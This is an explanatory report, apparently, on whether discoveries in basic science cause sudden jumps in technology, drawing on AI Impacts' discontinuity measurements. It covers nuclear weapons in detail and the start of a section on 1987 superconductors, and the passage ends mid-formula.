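# Do discoveries in basic science cause sudden jumps in technology?

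## The question and how a jump in progress is measured

Most technologies improve a little at a time. Occasionally, a single ship, bridge or material beats the old record by more than a century's worth of ordinary progress. The causes of these jumps matter to anyone who forecasts a technology from its past. One possible cause is a discovery in basic science, which is research into what nature contains and how it works rather than into any particular use.

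The question in its present form comes from an aside in Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), which described ten events that had each put some measure of technology at least a hundred years ahead of its earlier course. Two of them came soon after large revisions in physics: the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and a new superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough) in 1987. Grace found this interesting but was unsure what to make of it. Such revisions might be "ripe for discontinuity", or there might be so many of them that one or two would appear on any list of large jumps. From a glance at a list of discoveries, she estimated that the twentieth century had about 70 of similar importance. She thought that probably far fewer had immediately given people something new they could do; a better understanding of pulsars (collapsed stars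 that send out regular radio pulses), for example, had not. The list also included penicillin, but she and her colleagues had found no jump that it caused.

### Who collected the jumps, and why

Grace ran AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence. Researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, founded it, and Elon Musk provided some of its funding, according to Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. Its staff study questions that are hard to answer directly, such as whether AI will become far more capable all at once, so they split each one into smaller questions until they reach something a person can look up. Grace told Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that they often end up asking things like whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before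 Eli Whitney's.

The history of jumps is one of these smaller questions. Grace (2015) explained why it matters when the collection began. If AI improves gradually, its present speed and the distance left to cover help a forecaster estimate when it will match people. If it gets there in a jump, those figures are much less useful. The record of other technologies might show how common jumps are and what circumstances bring them about. She was already asking whether a jump usually comes from a huge intellectual insight, the discovery of a new natural phenomenon, or getting past a large upfront investment.

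At that point the collection held only a couple of very large jumps, and the two she described, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, both came from new physics. Five years later, two in ten of the very large jumps in the collection had come from new physics. This is a moderate reason to distrust the first impression, since people think of examples partly in order of fame, and the atomic bomb is famous.

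To find more cases, AI Impacts asked the public. Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, offered payment for examples of abrupt progress, and Hsu puts the payment at $50 to $500 for a strong example. The staff also posted the question on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs showing a sudden rise. These efforts produced about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

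For each suggestion they took up, the researchers needed a metric, a quantity they could track over time. Usually there were several to choose from. Progress in cotton gins, for example, could be measured by the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries. The researchers avoided metrics that somebody could rig to contain a jump, such as their own example of the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street. Otherwise, they largely chose metrics based on the available data. Around fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, version of April 2020) collects the finished work, which covers 21 case studies and 38 trends.

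Finding data was hard. To show that a technology jumped, researchers need to know how good its predecessors were just before. Grace explained to Filan that an apparent jump sometimes turns out not to be one, because nearly equal predecessors existed but nobody recorded them. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a jump of more than a thousand years of progress, but the researchers suspect that their own ignorance of early gins could explain both.

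### The formula

A discontinuity, in the project's sense, is a single advance that puts a metric at least ten years ahead of where its past rate would have put it. The size of a discontinuity is therefore a number of years:

D = (x₁ − x₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

Here x₀ is the last value recorded before the advance, x₁ is the new value, t₀ and t₁ are their dates, and r is how much the metric had been rising each year. Dividing by r converts the advance into years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting t₁ − t₀ removes the years that actually passed.

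In the project's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because of the subtraction, late progress does not count as a jump. If a metric does not change for a century and then gains exactly the century's expected progress in one step, D is zero.

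The measured size of a jump depends heavily on r, the past rate of progress, and choosing r involves judgement. AI Impacts used the average rate between the previous data point and an earlier one that it chose as the start of the current trend. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the researchers might compare a new point in 1992 only with progress since 1967. They didn't change the rate they expected after one surprising point, but after two in a row they expected the faster rate to continue.

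They also had to choose a shape. A linear trend adds the same amount every year. An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest, so that what counts is the ratio of the new value to the old one. For a metric growing by a fraction g each year the formula becomes:

D = log(x₁ / x₀) / log(1 + g) − (t₁ − t₀)

In the example of 600 and 800 units, the choice between a linear and an exponential trend makes little difference. Two units a year is a third of one per cent of 600, and exponential growth at that pace makes the discontinuity about 81 years instead of 95. The choice matters much more for very large advances. If a metric has been rising by one per cent of its present level each year and suddenly becomes a thousand times greater, the jump represents nearly 100,000 years of progress on a linear trend and about 700 on an exponential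 one. The researchers used one of these two trends unless the data clearly followed another, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards the exponential, which is the more cautious choice.

Sometimes neither shape fits well. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858 designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it rises without limit at a definite date. The warships used for comparison had been growing along something closer to the hyperbola.

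### "Large" and "robust"

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the past rate, and moderate if it equals between 10 and 100 years. The example above, at 95 years, is moderate but close to the threshold for large.

To make Grace's list of ten, a discontinuity had to be robust as well as large. Some trends are so noisy, or rest on so few data points, that a new value far from the line is not surprising. A researcher therefore judged case by case whether an advance clearly departed from an established trend, and counted the discontinuity as robust if it did. This test excluded balloon flights in 1784 and 1803, even though they come out at 1,032 and 1,693 years ahead of the previous record for altitude.

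### What a number of years leaves out

The formula divides by the old rate of progress, so the same advance counts as a bigger jump in a field that had been improving slowly. Suppose an invention suddenly doubles some metric. If the metric had been growing by 0.1 per cent a year, the doubling equals almost 700 years of progress at the old rate. At 7 per cent a year it equals about ten years, and at 40 per cent about two, which is too few to count as a discontinuity.

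The Eiffel Tower shows how far this can go with real data. Measured against the tallest structures ever built, it was roughly 10,000 years ahead of trend in 1889. The all-time record had barely moved since the pyramids. Measured against the tallest freestanding structure still in existence at each date, a record that can drop when a tower falls and then climb again, the same building was 54 years ahead. (Grace accepted only the smaller jump as robust.)

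Atlantic crossings also show that the size of a jump in years depends on how steep the earlier trend was. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liners, and AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the earlier trend for carrying a military payload across the ocean. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York about thirty-five-fold, from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. It was only about 500 years ahead of the trend, because aeroplanes had by then made the trend much steeper.

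A discovery in basic science that reaches a stagnant technology can produce thousands of years of "progress", while an equally powerful discovery in a field that is already advancing quickly may not register. A large D is therefore good evidence that a technology departed from its past trend, but poor evidence of how important the advance was or how much new knowledge went into it.

The rate of progress can also change without a jump. The land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, but from about the time of the first jet-propelled car it rose by 164 miles per hour each year. Even so, no single car was more than ten years ahead of a straight line fitted to all the records. A lasting change in how fast a metric improves is called a change of growth rate, and it often occurs together with a discontinuity. By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends changed rate fairly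 sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

### What the search found

The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Since one event can cause a jump in several trends at once, the number of separate events was lower, at 63. Twenty of the 88 discontinuities were robust, and 14 were both robust and large. Ten events produced those 14. They appear here with the metric that jumped and the approximate size of the jump:

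- 2650 BC: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt (height of structures, more than 1,000 years)
- 1858: the SS *Great Eastern* (size of ships, about 400 years)
- 1858: the first transatlantic telegraph cable (speed of a short message across the Atlantic, 2,085 years)
- 1866: the second transatlantic telegraph cable (the same metric, 1,335 years)
- 1918: the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away (altitude reached by a man-made object, 227 years)
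- 1919: the first non-stop transatlantic flight (speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic, 351 years for payloads)
- 1931: the George Washington Bridge in New York (longest bridge span, more than 100 years)
- 1945: the first nuclear weapons (explosive energy for a given weight, about 7,000 years)
- 1957: the first intercontinental ballistic missile (speed of a military payload across the Atlantic, about 500 years)
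- 1987: the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (highest temperature of superconduction, 140 years)

Grace's own list puts the missile in 1958, but her account of it dates the first successful test to August 1957.

Four of the ten come from trends in the speed of crossing one ocean. A project that focused more on materials or medicine would have found a different ten, and quite possibly a different share of them would have depended on new science. The list is also inexact. Grace would not have been surprised if more work had changed one or two entries, though she would have been if it had added or removed more than three. That is accurate enough for her broad conclusions, but changing one or two entries could remove a pattern that consists of only two.

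The figures also don't show how often technologies jump in general. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust discontinuity, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, and they offer the percentage as a loose upper bound. A member of the team commented on the forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* that the 38 trends had already passed an earlier round of checking.

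The researchers sorted their trends by what each one measured. Eight concerned physical quantities, such as the intensity of artificial light or the energy of particles in an accelerator, and these averaged one discontinuity each. Sixteen concerned features of products, such as the size of ships, and these averaged 4.6. If closeness to physics made a trend jumpy, the physical quantities should have had the higher average. But this is weak evidence about the role of basic science, because the trends were sorted by what they measured, not by what caused their jumps. Grace left open whether more fundamental science is more likely to be discontinuous.

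### What counts as a basic-science update

Grace did not define "basic science updates", and the answer to her question depends partly on what counts as one. A workable definition is a discovery that changes what scientists believe exists or is possible in nature, whether it is a new phenomenon, a new class of material or a new theory. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, qualifies, and so do the ceramic superconductors of the 1980s, which worked at temperatures physicists had thought too high for superconductivity.

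An invention, by contrast, puts together a device or a method, and it can do so entirely within what scientists already accept. The *Great Eastern* was an extraordinary ship, but it did not require anyone to revise physics. The George Washington Bridge is a closer case. Its deck was much thinner for its length than was usual, and its designer relied on a theory, still unconfirmed at the time, that a longer deck needs proportionally less stiffness because its own weight steadies it. The theory was new knowledge, but it concerned how to apply familiar mechanics to bridges and did not change the accepted picture of nature, so it falls outside the definition.

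A capability is something that people can now do or build, rather than something they now understand. New understanding can come without a new capability, and the reverse is also true. Astronomers learned a great deal from pulsars without giving engineers anything to build. The telegraph cable of 1858 let people send a short message across the Atlantic much faster than a ship could carry it, but it relied on physics of electric currents that was already decades old. Only capabilities can change a technological metric, so a discovery has to lead to one before it can cause a jump, which may take a long time or never happen.

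This report considers three answers to Grace's question. The first is that new science causes jumps, because a discovery makes possible a range of performance that no refinement of the older methods could have reached, and the first device to use it lands far above the trend. The second is that scientists make so many important discoveries that a couple of the largest jumps were bound to follow one by coincidence, even if discoveries are not especially likely to cause jumps. The third is that jumps mainly have other causes, such as a threshold that a technology had to cross before its progress counted, exceptional spending or unusual demand, and that the discovery is at most one cause among several.

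## The case for new science as a cause of jumps, from nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the largest figure on Grace's list, about 7,000 years of progress, and they followed a discovery in physics by less than seven years. If new science causes jumps anywhere, it should be here. The argument that it did has four steps:

1. Nature has gaps between the scales of its phenomena. Nuclear reactions release thousands to millions of times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and nothing lies in between.
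2. A discovery can give people access to a scale far above the one they have been using.
3. No weak version of the new technology is available to fill the gap, so the first one that works is already far above the old trend.
4. The discovery comes late, when people are rich and skilled enough to exploit it at once, so there is no long period of small beginnings.

If all four conditions hold, the discovery almost automatically causes a jump. If weak versions of the technology are available, or if people spend a century working up to strong ones, the same discovery might only change the growth rate.

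### Technology as the use of phenomena

A general theory by the economist W. Brian Arthur supports the first half of this argument. In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) argues that every technology exploits some phenomenon. A clock, for example, relies on a pendulum or quartz crystal oscillating at a fixed frequency. A phenomenon does not come with a use, and Arthur calls the idea of using it a principle. In radar, the phenomenon is that metal objects reflect radio waves, and the principle is the idea of using those reflections to find aircraft.

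Arthur counts a technology as radically new if it achieves its purpose by a different principle from the one used before. By this definition, James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because Watt added a component and kept the principle, however much his engine mattered to the economy. The jet engine was radically new because it replaced the piston engine and propeller with a different way of pushing an aircraft forward.

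Most new technologies are combinations of older ones, but nobody could have made an MRI scanner just by recombining flint and obsidian, the materials of 10,000 years ago. Arthur (2009) explains in *Does Technology Evolve?* that people must also occasionally put a newly discovered phenomenon to use, which for the scanner was the magnetic behaviour of atomic nuclei. Arthur adds in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* that we would have had different technologies in a universe with different phenomena.

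Each principle therefore seems to have a limit that depends on the phenomenon behind it. Engineers can get closer to the limit by refining their devices, but to go beyond it they need another phenomenon, which somebody has to discover first.

However, this doesn't yet explain jumps. The new ceiling may be only a little higher than the old one. Even if it is much higher, the first device may fall far short of it. Arthur writes that the initial demonstration may be weak, and that a robust version emerges only after further efforts and better components.

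Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that people may introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, rather than waiting until it works well. This may be why jet-propelled cars, despite their greater potential, changed the growth rate of the land speed record without causing a jump. So Arthur's theory gives a good reason to expect new science to raise what technology can eventually do, but it does not by itself explain why explosives improved in one step.

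### From radioactivity to the bomb

Physicists knew that atoms held a lot of energy long before they knew how to release it. By 1903, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had established that the energy of radioactivity was more than a million times that of any earlier known source on Earth, according to *The Central Role of Energy*, an article on Soddy's thought. Soddy proposed a bomb to British military engineers in 1904, and H. G. Wells put atomic weapons into a novel in 1914. But each radioactive substance releases its energy at its own rate, and nobody could speed it up.

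By the early 1930s experimenters could break up some nuclei with beams of particles, but they put far more energy into the beams than they got back. In September 1933 Rutherford told an audience in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from this was "talking moonshine", according to a report in *The Times* quoted by Today in Science History. This was a reasonable view of the reactions he was discussing, though people often cite it as a blunder. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* credits Rutherford with understanding better than anyone how much energy the atom held. He had feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

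In the same year Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Germany for London, thought of a way to release the energy. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, a particle without electric charge, in 1932. Szilard realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two or more, these could strike other nuclei and the reaction would keep itself going. According to AI Impacts' survey of early efforts to avert technological risks, he patented this chain reaction and by 1934 anticipated its use in explosives. By 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret, but he still did not know of any nucleus that would behave in this way.

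In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, a process called fission. The news reached American physicists within weeks. Leo Szilard then persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 about the danger of a German atomic bomb. According to Physics World, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb.

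The official response was small at first. A US government committee on uranium met in October 1939 with a budget of $6,000 for neutron experiments. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The United States entered the war that December, and the US Army set up the Manhattan Project in 1942. Its scientists tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

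Few physicists foresaw nuclear weapons more than a few years ahead. According to Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, physicists did not generally think such weapons possible until about 1939. Szilard was such a rare exception that Grace wrote a 72-page study of him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly to check whether he had really predicted the weapons years in advance and acted to reduce the risk (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

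Rutherford and Soddy's finding was clearly a discovery in basic science, and it revealed the new scale of energy, but it had no effect on the power of explosives over the next 35 years. Fission was a narrower discovery, but it made far more powerful explosives possible because it provided a way to release energy that physicists already knew was there. Nuclear weapons are therefore much stronger evidence about discoveries that give access to a new scale than about discoveries that only show that one exists.

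### The size of the gap

These are some of the figures Grace took from Wikipedia for the energy in each material, in megajoules per kilogram. One megajoule can heat roughly three litres of cold water to boiling.

| Material | Source of the energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | chemical | 3 |
| TNT | chemical | 4.6 |
| Wood | chemical | 16.2 |
| Body fat or vegetable fat | chemical | 37 |
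| Petrol | chemical | 44.4 |
| Compressed hydrogen | chemical | 142 |
| Tritium (radioactive hydrogen) | nuclear decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium in a breeder reactor | nuclear fission | 80,620,000 |

The figure for uranium assumes a breeder reactor, which can use nearly all of the metal as fuel. It is about 17.5 million times the figure for TNT. Tritium, the lowest nuclear entry in the table, has a figure about 4,000 times that of hydrogen, the highest chemical entry, and nothing in the table falls between them. Grace suggests that this gap may exist because chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force, while nuclear reactions draw on the strong force that holds the nucleus together.

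TNT is low even among the chemical entries in the table. A kilogram of it holds less energy than a kilogram of wood, and it explodes because it releases that energy very fast. Chemists had less room to improve explosives than this comparison might suggest, because wood and petrol burn with oxygen from the air, whose weight the table leaves out, while a conventional high explosive generally has to carry its own. Even an impossible explosive with hydrogen's 142 megajoules per kilogram would have been only about 31 times as energetic as TNT, whereas the bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful by weight.

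AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the jump with the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that would do the same work as a unit mass of the explosive. Grace (2015) writes that a weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up more than three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later.

The calculation is easy to reproduce. Early gunpowder had a factor of about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 had one of about 1.8. Fat Man, the bomb used on Nagasaki, had a factor of about 4,500. Counting progress in doublings gives:

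- from 800 to 1942: log₂(1.8 / 0.5) ≈ 1.85 doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 618 years
- from 1942 to 1945: log₂(4,500 / 1.8) ≈ 11.3 doublings
- size of the jump: 11.3 × 618 − 3 ≈ 7,000 years

Other assumptions change the number, but it remains very large. When the researchers left out early gunpowder and fitted an exponential to the later explosives, they still got more than three thousand years. With a linear trend, the figures above would give about four million years. The researchers did not collect data on every explosive between 800 and 1942, but the ones they know of fall within a narrow range. They also counted the weight of the whole bomb for nuclear weapons but only the explosive material for the others, which makes the jump look slightly smaller than it was.

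The extremely slow earlier trend inflates the figure. But even if the power of explosives had been doubling every ten years, more than sixty times as fast as it really was, the 11.3 doublings would have equaled about 110 years of progress, enough for a large discontinuity.

The first nuclear weapons also used very little of the energy theoretically available. Per kilogram of bomb, Fat Man delivered about one four-thousandth of the energy that the table gives for a kilogram of uranium. Weapons improved very quickly afterwards. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) reports that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as potent as TNT. That is about 1,100 times as potent as the best in 1945, though by then designers were using nuclear fusion as well as fission. So the 1945 bomb was a feeble first version by nuclear standards, as Arthur would expect. It was still thousands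 of times as potent as TNT, because the gap between nuclear and chemical energy was much larger than the bomb's shortfall.

The most general lesson of the case is probably that a new phenomenon can cause a jump even if the first device is bad, provided that its advantage is much larger than what first devices usually lose through poor design. Few discoveries offer an advantage as large as the factor of several million in this case.

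### Whether the first weapons could have been feeble

Grace asked in February 2015 why nuclear weapons hadn't started out no more powerful than weak chemical bombs and then improved, as jet cars did from their own weak start. Her answer was critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. With less, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. She was unsure how much weaker the first weapons could have been, but thought really feeble ones "were basically out".

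She concluded that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and had put a tiny effort into weapons research every year, they would never have seen a nuclear bomb only slightly better than TNT. At some point they would have gone from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

A commenter on her post replied that this was not really true, because engineers can make nuclear devices almost arbitrarily small. The Davy Crockett, an American Cold War weapon, had a yield equal to about ten tons of TNT. The commenter estimated that this was less than half the power of the Lochnagar mine, conventional explosives that British forces set off under the German lines in 1916. A suspected North Korean test was so small that it could have been either a nuclear weapon that failed to explode properly or a tunnel full of ordinary explosives. The commenter suggested that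 the scarcity of material, the ease of going straight to a full weapon and what the military thought it needed may explain why nobody built a small weapon before 1945.

A second commenter pointed out that Grace probably meant power for a given weight. The Davy Crockett was light, so by that measure it is much more like other nuclear weapons than its small yield suggests. The commenter also thought that the possibility of weak devices mattered only if they would have been significantly easier to make than strong ones. If they would have been just as difficult, nobody would have built one first, and the possibility would not have affected the trend.

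Later history gives Grace some support. Low-yield weapons came after the powerful ones, and designers had to do a lot of further research to bring yields down towards those of the largest conventional bombs. This suggests that the Manhattan Project could not easily have started with small weapons.

But the first version could also have been heavier. Without a war, the builders might have started with a test device that demonstrated the physics but was too large for any aircraft to carry. It would have been useless as a weapon, and because the project measures power by weight, the extra weight would have made the jump smaller. If the first device had had the same yield as Fat Man but weighed ten times as much, it would still have been 450 times as powerful as TNT by weight, and the jump would have been worth nearly 5,000 years. To remove the jump completely, a device with a yield of 20,000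 tons of TNT would have had to weigh about 11,000 tons.

Grace had made a related point in January, a month before her argument about critical mass. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if weapons had grown gradually stronger over that whole period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the historical rate. She concluded that the behaviour of chain reactions could explain only a tiny part of the discontinuity. The important difference from older explosives was that their chain reactions were chemical.

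The two posts are compatible if one separates the size of the change from the number of steps it took. The difference in energy scales explains why explosives became thousands of times more powerful within a few years. Critical mass and the difficulty of making small weapons help explain why this happened in one step instead of five or six. By the project's definition, five or six steps in seven years would probably have been large discontinuities too. So the claim that no weak version was available is doubtful as Grace first stated it, but the argument doesn't need the claim to be that strong.

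### Physics, money and scarce materials

The obvious alternative to physics as an explanation is money. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, or $20 billion on another estimate, and Grace puts the spending at roughly 1 per cent of American GDP in 1943, spread over a few years. She found it surprising that progress in explosives was very slow until America spent a huge amount on them, and then very fast, even though the physical explanation makes the money irrelevant.

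Without fission, the same government funding would have been limited to chemical energy, and even hydrogen holds only 31 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. A big chemical programme might still have produced a discontinuity, because the old trend was so flat, but it would have been far smaller than 11 doublings.

Nuclear weapons would have come later if fission had been discovered but less money had been spent on building them. German, Japanese and Soviet scientists also knew about fission during the war, but their governments spent less on it. In 1942 the German army handed its project to a civilian research council, and the project never came close to producing a weapon. A Japanese committee concluded in 1943 that a bomb was feasible but that nobody was likely to build one before the war ended. Only the United States, with British help, paid for a full programme, and it had a weapon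 by 1945.

A delay would have barely changed the measured jump. If the first bomb had appeared in 1995 instead of 1945, with no progress in the meantime, the discontinuity would have fallen only from about 7,000 years to about 6,950. Physics therefore explains nearly all of the jump's size, while money explains when it happened. A fifty-year delay would matter much more for a jump of 100 or 150 years.

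These are guesses about a history that happened only once. In a study of the bomb's development, Ord (2022) warns that developing a world-changing technology is complex and partly random, and might go differently a second time. A slow and cheap programme might have found intermediate steps that nobody looked for in the rush.

Grace also considered whether the physics might explain the spending. If nuclear weapons could only be powerful and expensive, a government that wanted any had to spend a lot at once. If a range of cheaper, weaker weapons had been available, it might sensibly have spent less. Similarly, if a shop sells toothpaste only in large buckets, people will buy a bucket, and it may be a good deal, but hardly anyone will want one if the shop also sells small tubes.

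Grace's other explanation is that America was paying for speed. The project spent around half its budget pursuing several methods of enriching uranium in parallel, and other countries' later programmes were much cheaper. The weapons may have been worth having even at a price greatly inflated by haste. Neither explanation accounts for what she considers the one real coincidence, that a discovery leading to weapons of unprecedented power came just before the largest war in history.

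Grace noticed that America tried to build a nuclear bomb almost as soon as the idea seemed feasible, rather than saving up for it over a long period. This suggests that a nuclear weapon was already worth the cost when the discovery came, so people could exploit it at once. But the war made every weapon worth more. If the world had been at peace in 1939, governments might not have used the same discovery for some years.

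About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing the fissile material. People still disagree about what this means. Some think the energy of a nuclear explosion is only part of the explanation for the sudden jump, because learning to produce the material in quantity was a large part of the technological progress. The material was also so expensive that the builders had a strong reason not to make a series of crude trial versions. They first solved many practical problems on paper and in laboratories, so the first complete device was already close to a usable weapon. The laser had at least as large an advantage over older light sources in some respects, but trying one out was cheap, and the first laser was not very useful.

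People on the other side regard the scarcity of fissile material and the critical mass as facts of nature, and think either one was enough to rule out a weaker trial weapon. They also point out that the Hiroshima bomb was far more powerful than any conventional bomb, even though its design was fairly simple and inefficient.

The laser had a similar advantage in physics, but experimenting with it cost much less. The comparison suggests that the expense of fissile material helped make the first nuclear weapon as good as it was. The jump may therefore have been more abrupt than physics alone required, though the two technologies differ in many other ways. The comparison doesn't suggest that cheaper material would have produced a smooth trend, because even a device ten times heavier would have been far ahead of TNT.

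Arthur gives engineering more credit for the bomb than Grace does. He says many groups of physicists understood the basic idea by the late 1930s, but it remained only a vision until the war created a need for it. Turning the idea into a weapon meant solving technical problems so hard that people have come to think of their solution as the actual invention. He concludes that both a phenomenon and a need started the process. On this view, the discovery of fission was necessary for the jump but far from sufficient.

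### Measured by cost

So far the metric has been power for a given weight. A government at war might care more about power for a given amount of money, and here the jump seems to disappear. AI Impacts estimated the cost of explosive energy equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
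| Early nuclear weapons, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear weapons, average including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

By this measure, the first nuclear weapons were slightly worse than TNT even without development costs, and about ten times worse with them.

Both cost figures are rough. The marginal cost (the cost of making one more bomb) comes from an anecdote. Just before the flight to Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot if he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot guessed about $25 million, or about $335 million in 2014 dollars. Dividing that by a yield of 20,000 tons gives about $16,800 a ton. For the average, AI Impacts divided the $20 billion estimate of the project's cost among the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests, which had a combined yield of about 180,000 tons. The average depends heavily on this cut-off, because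 including later bombs would reduce each bomb's share of the development cost.

The comparison is probably also biased against nuclear weapons. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, while those for nuclear weapons cover more of the bomb. A proper comparison would also include delivery. Grace notes that one aircraft can deliver a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs takes many aircraft, and the aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. The cost of delivering an explosion quite possibly did fall suddenly in 1945, even though the cost of the explosive did not.

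AI Impacts had no long record of earlier prices, so it could not calculate whether there was a discontinuity in cost. It concluded only that nuclear weapons were unlikely to have been surprisingly cheap for their power. American plans from 2013 suggest that the cost eventually fell far below that of TNT, to around $400 a ton. This figure is especially uncertain because some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones, but the fall looks more like rapid improvement after nuclear weapons were introduced than a jump.

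Grace considered a theory that would explain why costs behaved so differently from power. If every possible project gets slightly cheaper each year, and people carry out each one as soon as it is worth the money, then no project will be a great bargain when it is first carried out. A great bargain would already have been worth the money the year before, so somebody would have done it then. Under this theory, a new technology could suddenly be very powerful, but only if it was also very expensive.

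Nuclear weapons appear to fit the theory, since they came from new science and were a sudden jump. But Grace rejected this reading because the theory's mechanism was missing. Nobody had decided in 1930 that nuclear weapons were too expensive and waited for the price to fall. Physicists did not generally believe such weapons were possible, and once governments took the possibility seriously, they thought the weapons worth a significant part of national income. The similar cost of nuclear and conventional explosives in 1945 may therefore have been largely an accident.

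This is perhaps the best argument for treating basic science as a special cause of jumps. Progress is ordinarily smooth because people can see an improvement coming and start on it when it is barely worthwhile. They cannot do this with something they believe to be impossible. By the time a discovery changes their minds, the technology may have been worth building for years, and all of the accumulated benefit is available at once. With nuclear weapons, this benefit should have appeared most clearly in value for money, but the available data, which are poor, show no sign of a jump there.

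Grace also suggested that progress may be smoother in the things people care most about, because they search hardest for small improvements there. People cared more about the cost of explosives than about their weight. If so, the bomb's enormous discontinuity is partly a result of choosing the less important metric. But she thought the cost of deploying weapons might be an exception, and weight mattered a good deal when carrying a bomb across an ocean.

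Some critics think that comparing costs overlooks why the atomic bomb mattered. They argue that with enough metrics to choose from, someone can find a smooth trend behind almost any event, even one that changed the world. In their view, the bomb mattered because physics allows a weapon with around a million times the energy density of a chemical explosive, and this fact, rather than the price per ton of TNT, shaped international politics after 1945.

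The critics are right that the choice of metric can hide what was important, but the cost figures are still useful to a forecaster. They suggest that a discovery in physics can transform quantities that depend directly on physics, such as energy per kilogram, without immediately transforming those that also depend on factories and labour. The theory that new science causes jumps is not enough on its own to predict which metric will jump.

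The same critics argue that forecasters should have studied the physics instead of the trend in explosives, because careful measurements of the masses of uranium and lighter elements show how much energy is released when uranium turns into those elements. They are right about the size of the jump, which Rutherford and Soddy had a fair idea of by 1903. But the physics would not have helped forecasters predict the date, because until 1938 nobody knew of a reaction that could release the energy on a useful scale.

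## Superconductors and the jump of 1987

Nuclear physicists had a fair idea of how much energy atoms held decades before anyone could release it. Physicists who studied superconductors had no comparable warning. At the start of 1986, most of them thought the record temperature for superconductivity could rise only a little further, but about a year later it was four times as high.

Below its critical temperature, a superconductor carries a steady current without losing energy as heat. Physicists give this temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but are counted from absolute zero, −273 °C. In 1911, in Leiden, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury, which has a critical temperature of 4.2 K.

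Over the next six decades, researchers raised the record by trying other metals and their compounds. Niobium nitride reached 16 K in 1941, and a compound of niobium and germanium reached 23.2 K in 1973. The record had risen 19 K in 62 years, or about 0.31 K a year. It then did not change for more than twelve years.

### Did theory set a limit of 30 K?

BCS theory, the standard theory of superconductivity, does not set an upper limit of 30 K on the superconducting temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that theory at the time "apparently" did set this limit, based on a Cambridge teaching page that attributes it to BCS theory. If that were right, the materials of 1986 and 1987 would have contradicted a theory that had won a Nobel Prize, which would be an unusually clear basic-science update.

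The theory is named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, who published it in 1957. Electrons normally repel each other. But an electron moving through a crystal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it, and the extra positive charge attracts a second electron. In this way, crystal vibrations called phonons can bind electrons into pairs that move without resistance. Heat breaks the pairs apart. Physicists call superconductors that work this way conventional.

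In its simplest form, the theory gives the critical temperature as:

T = 1.14 × Θ × exp(−1 / NV)

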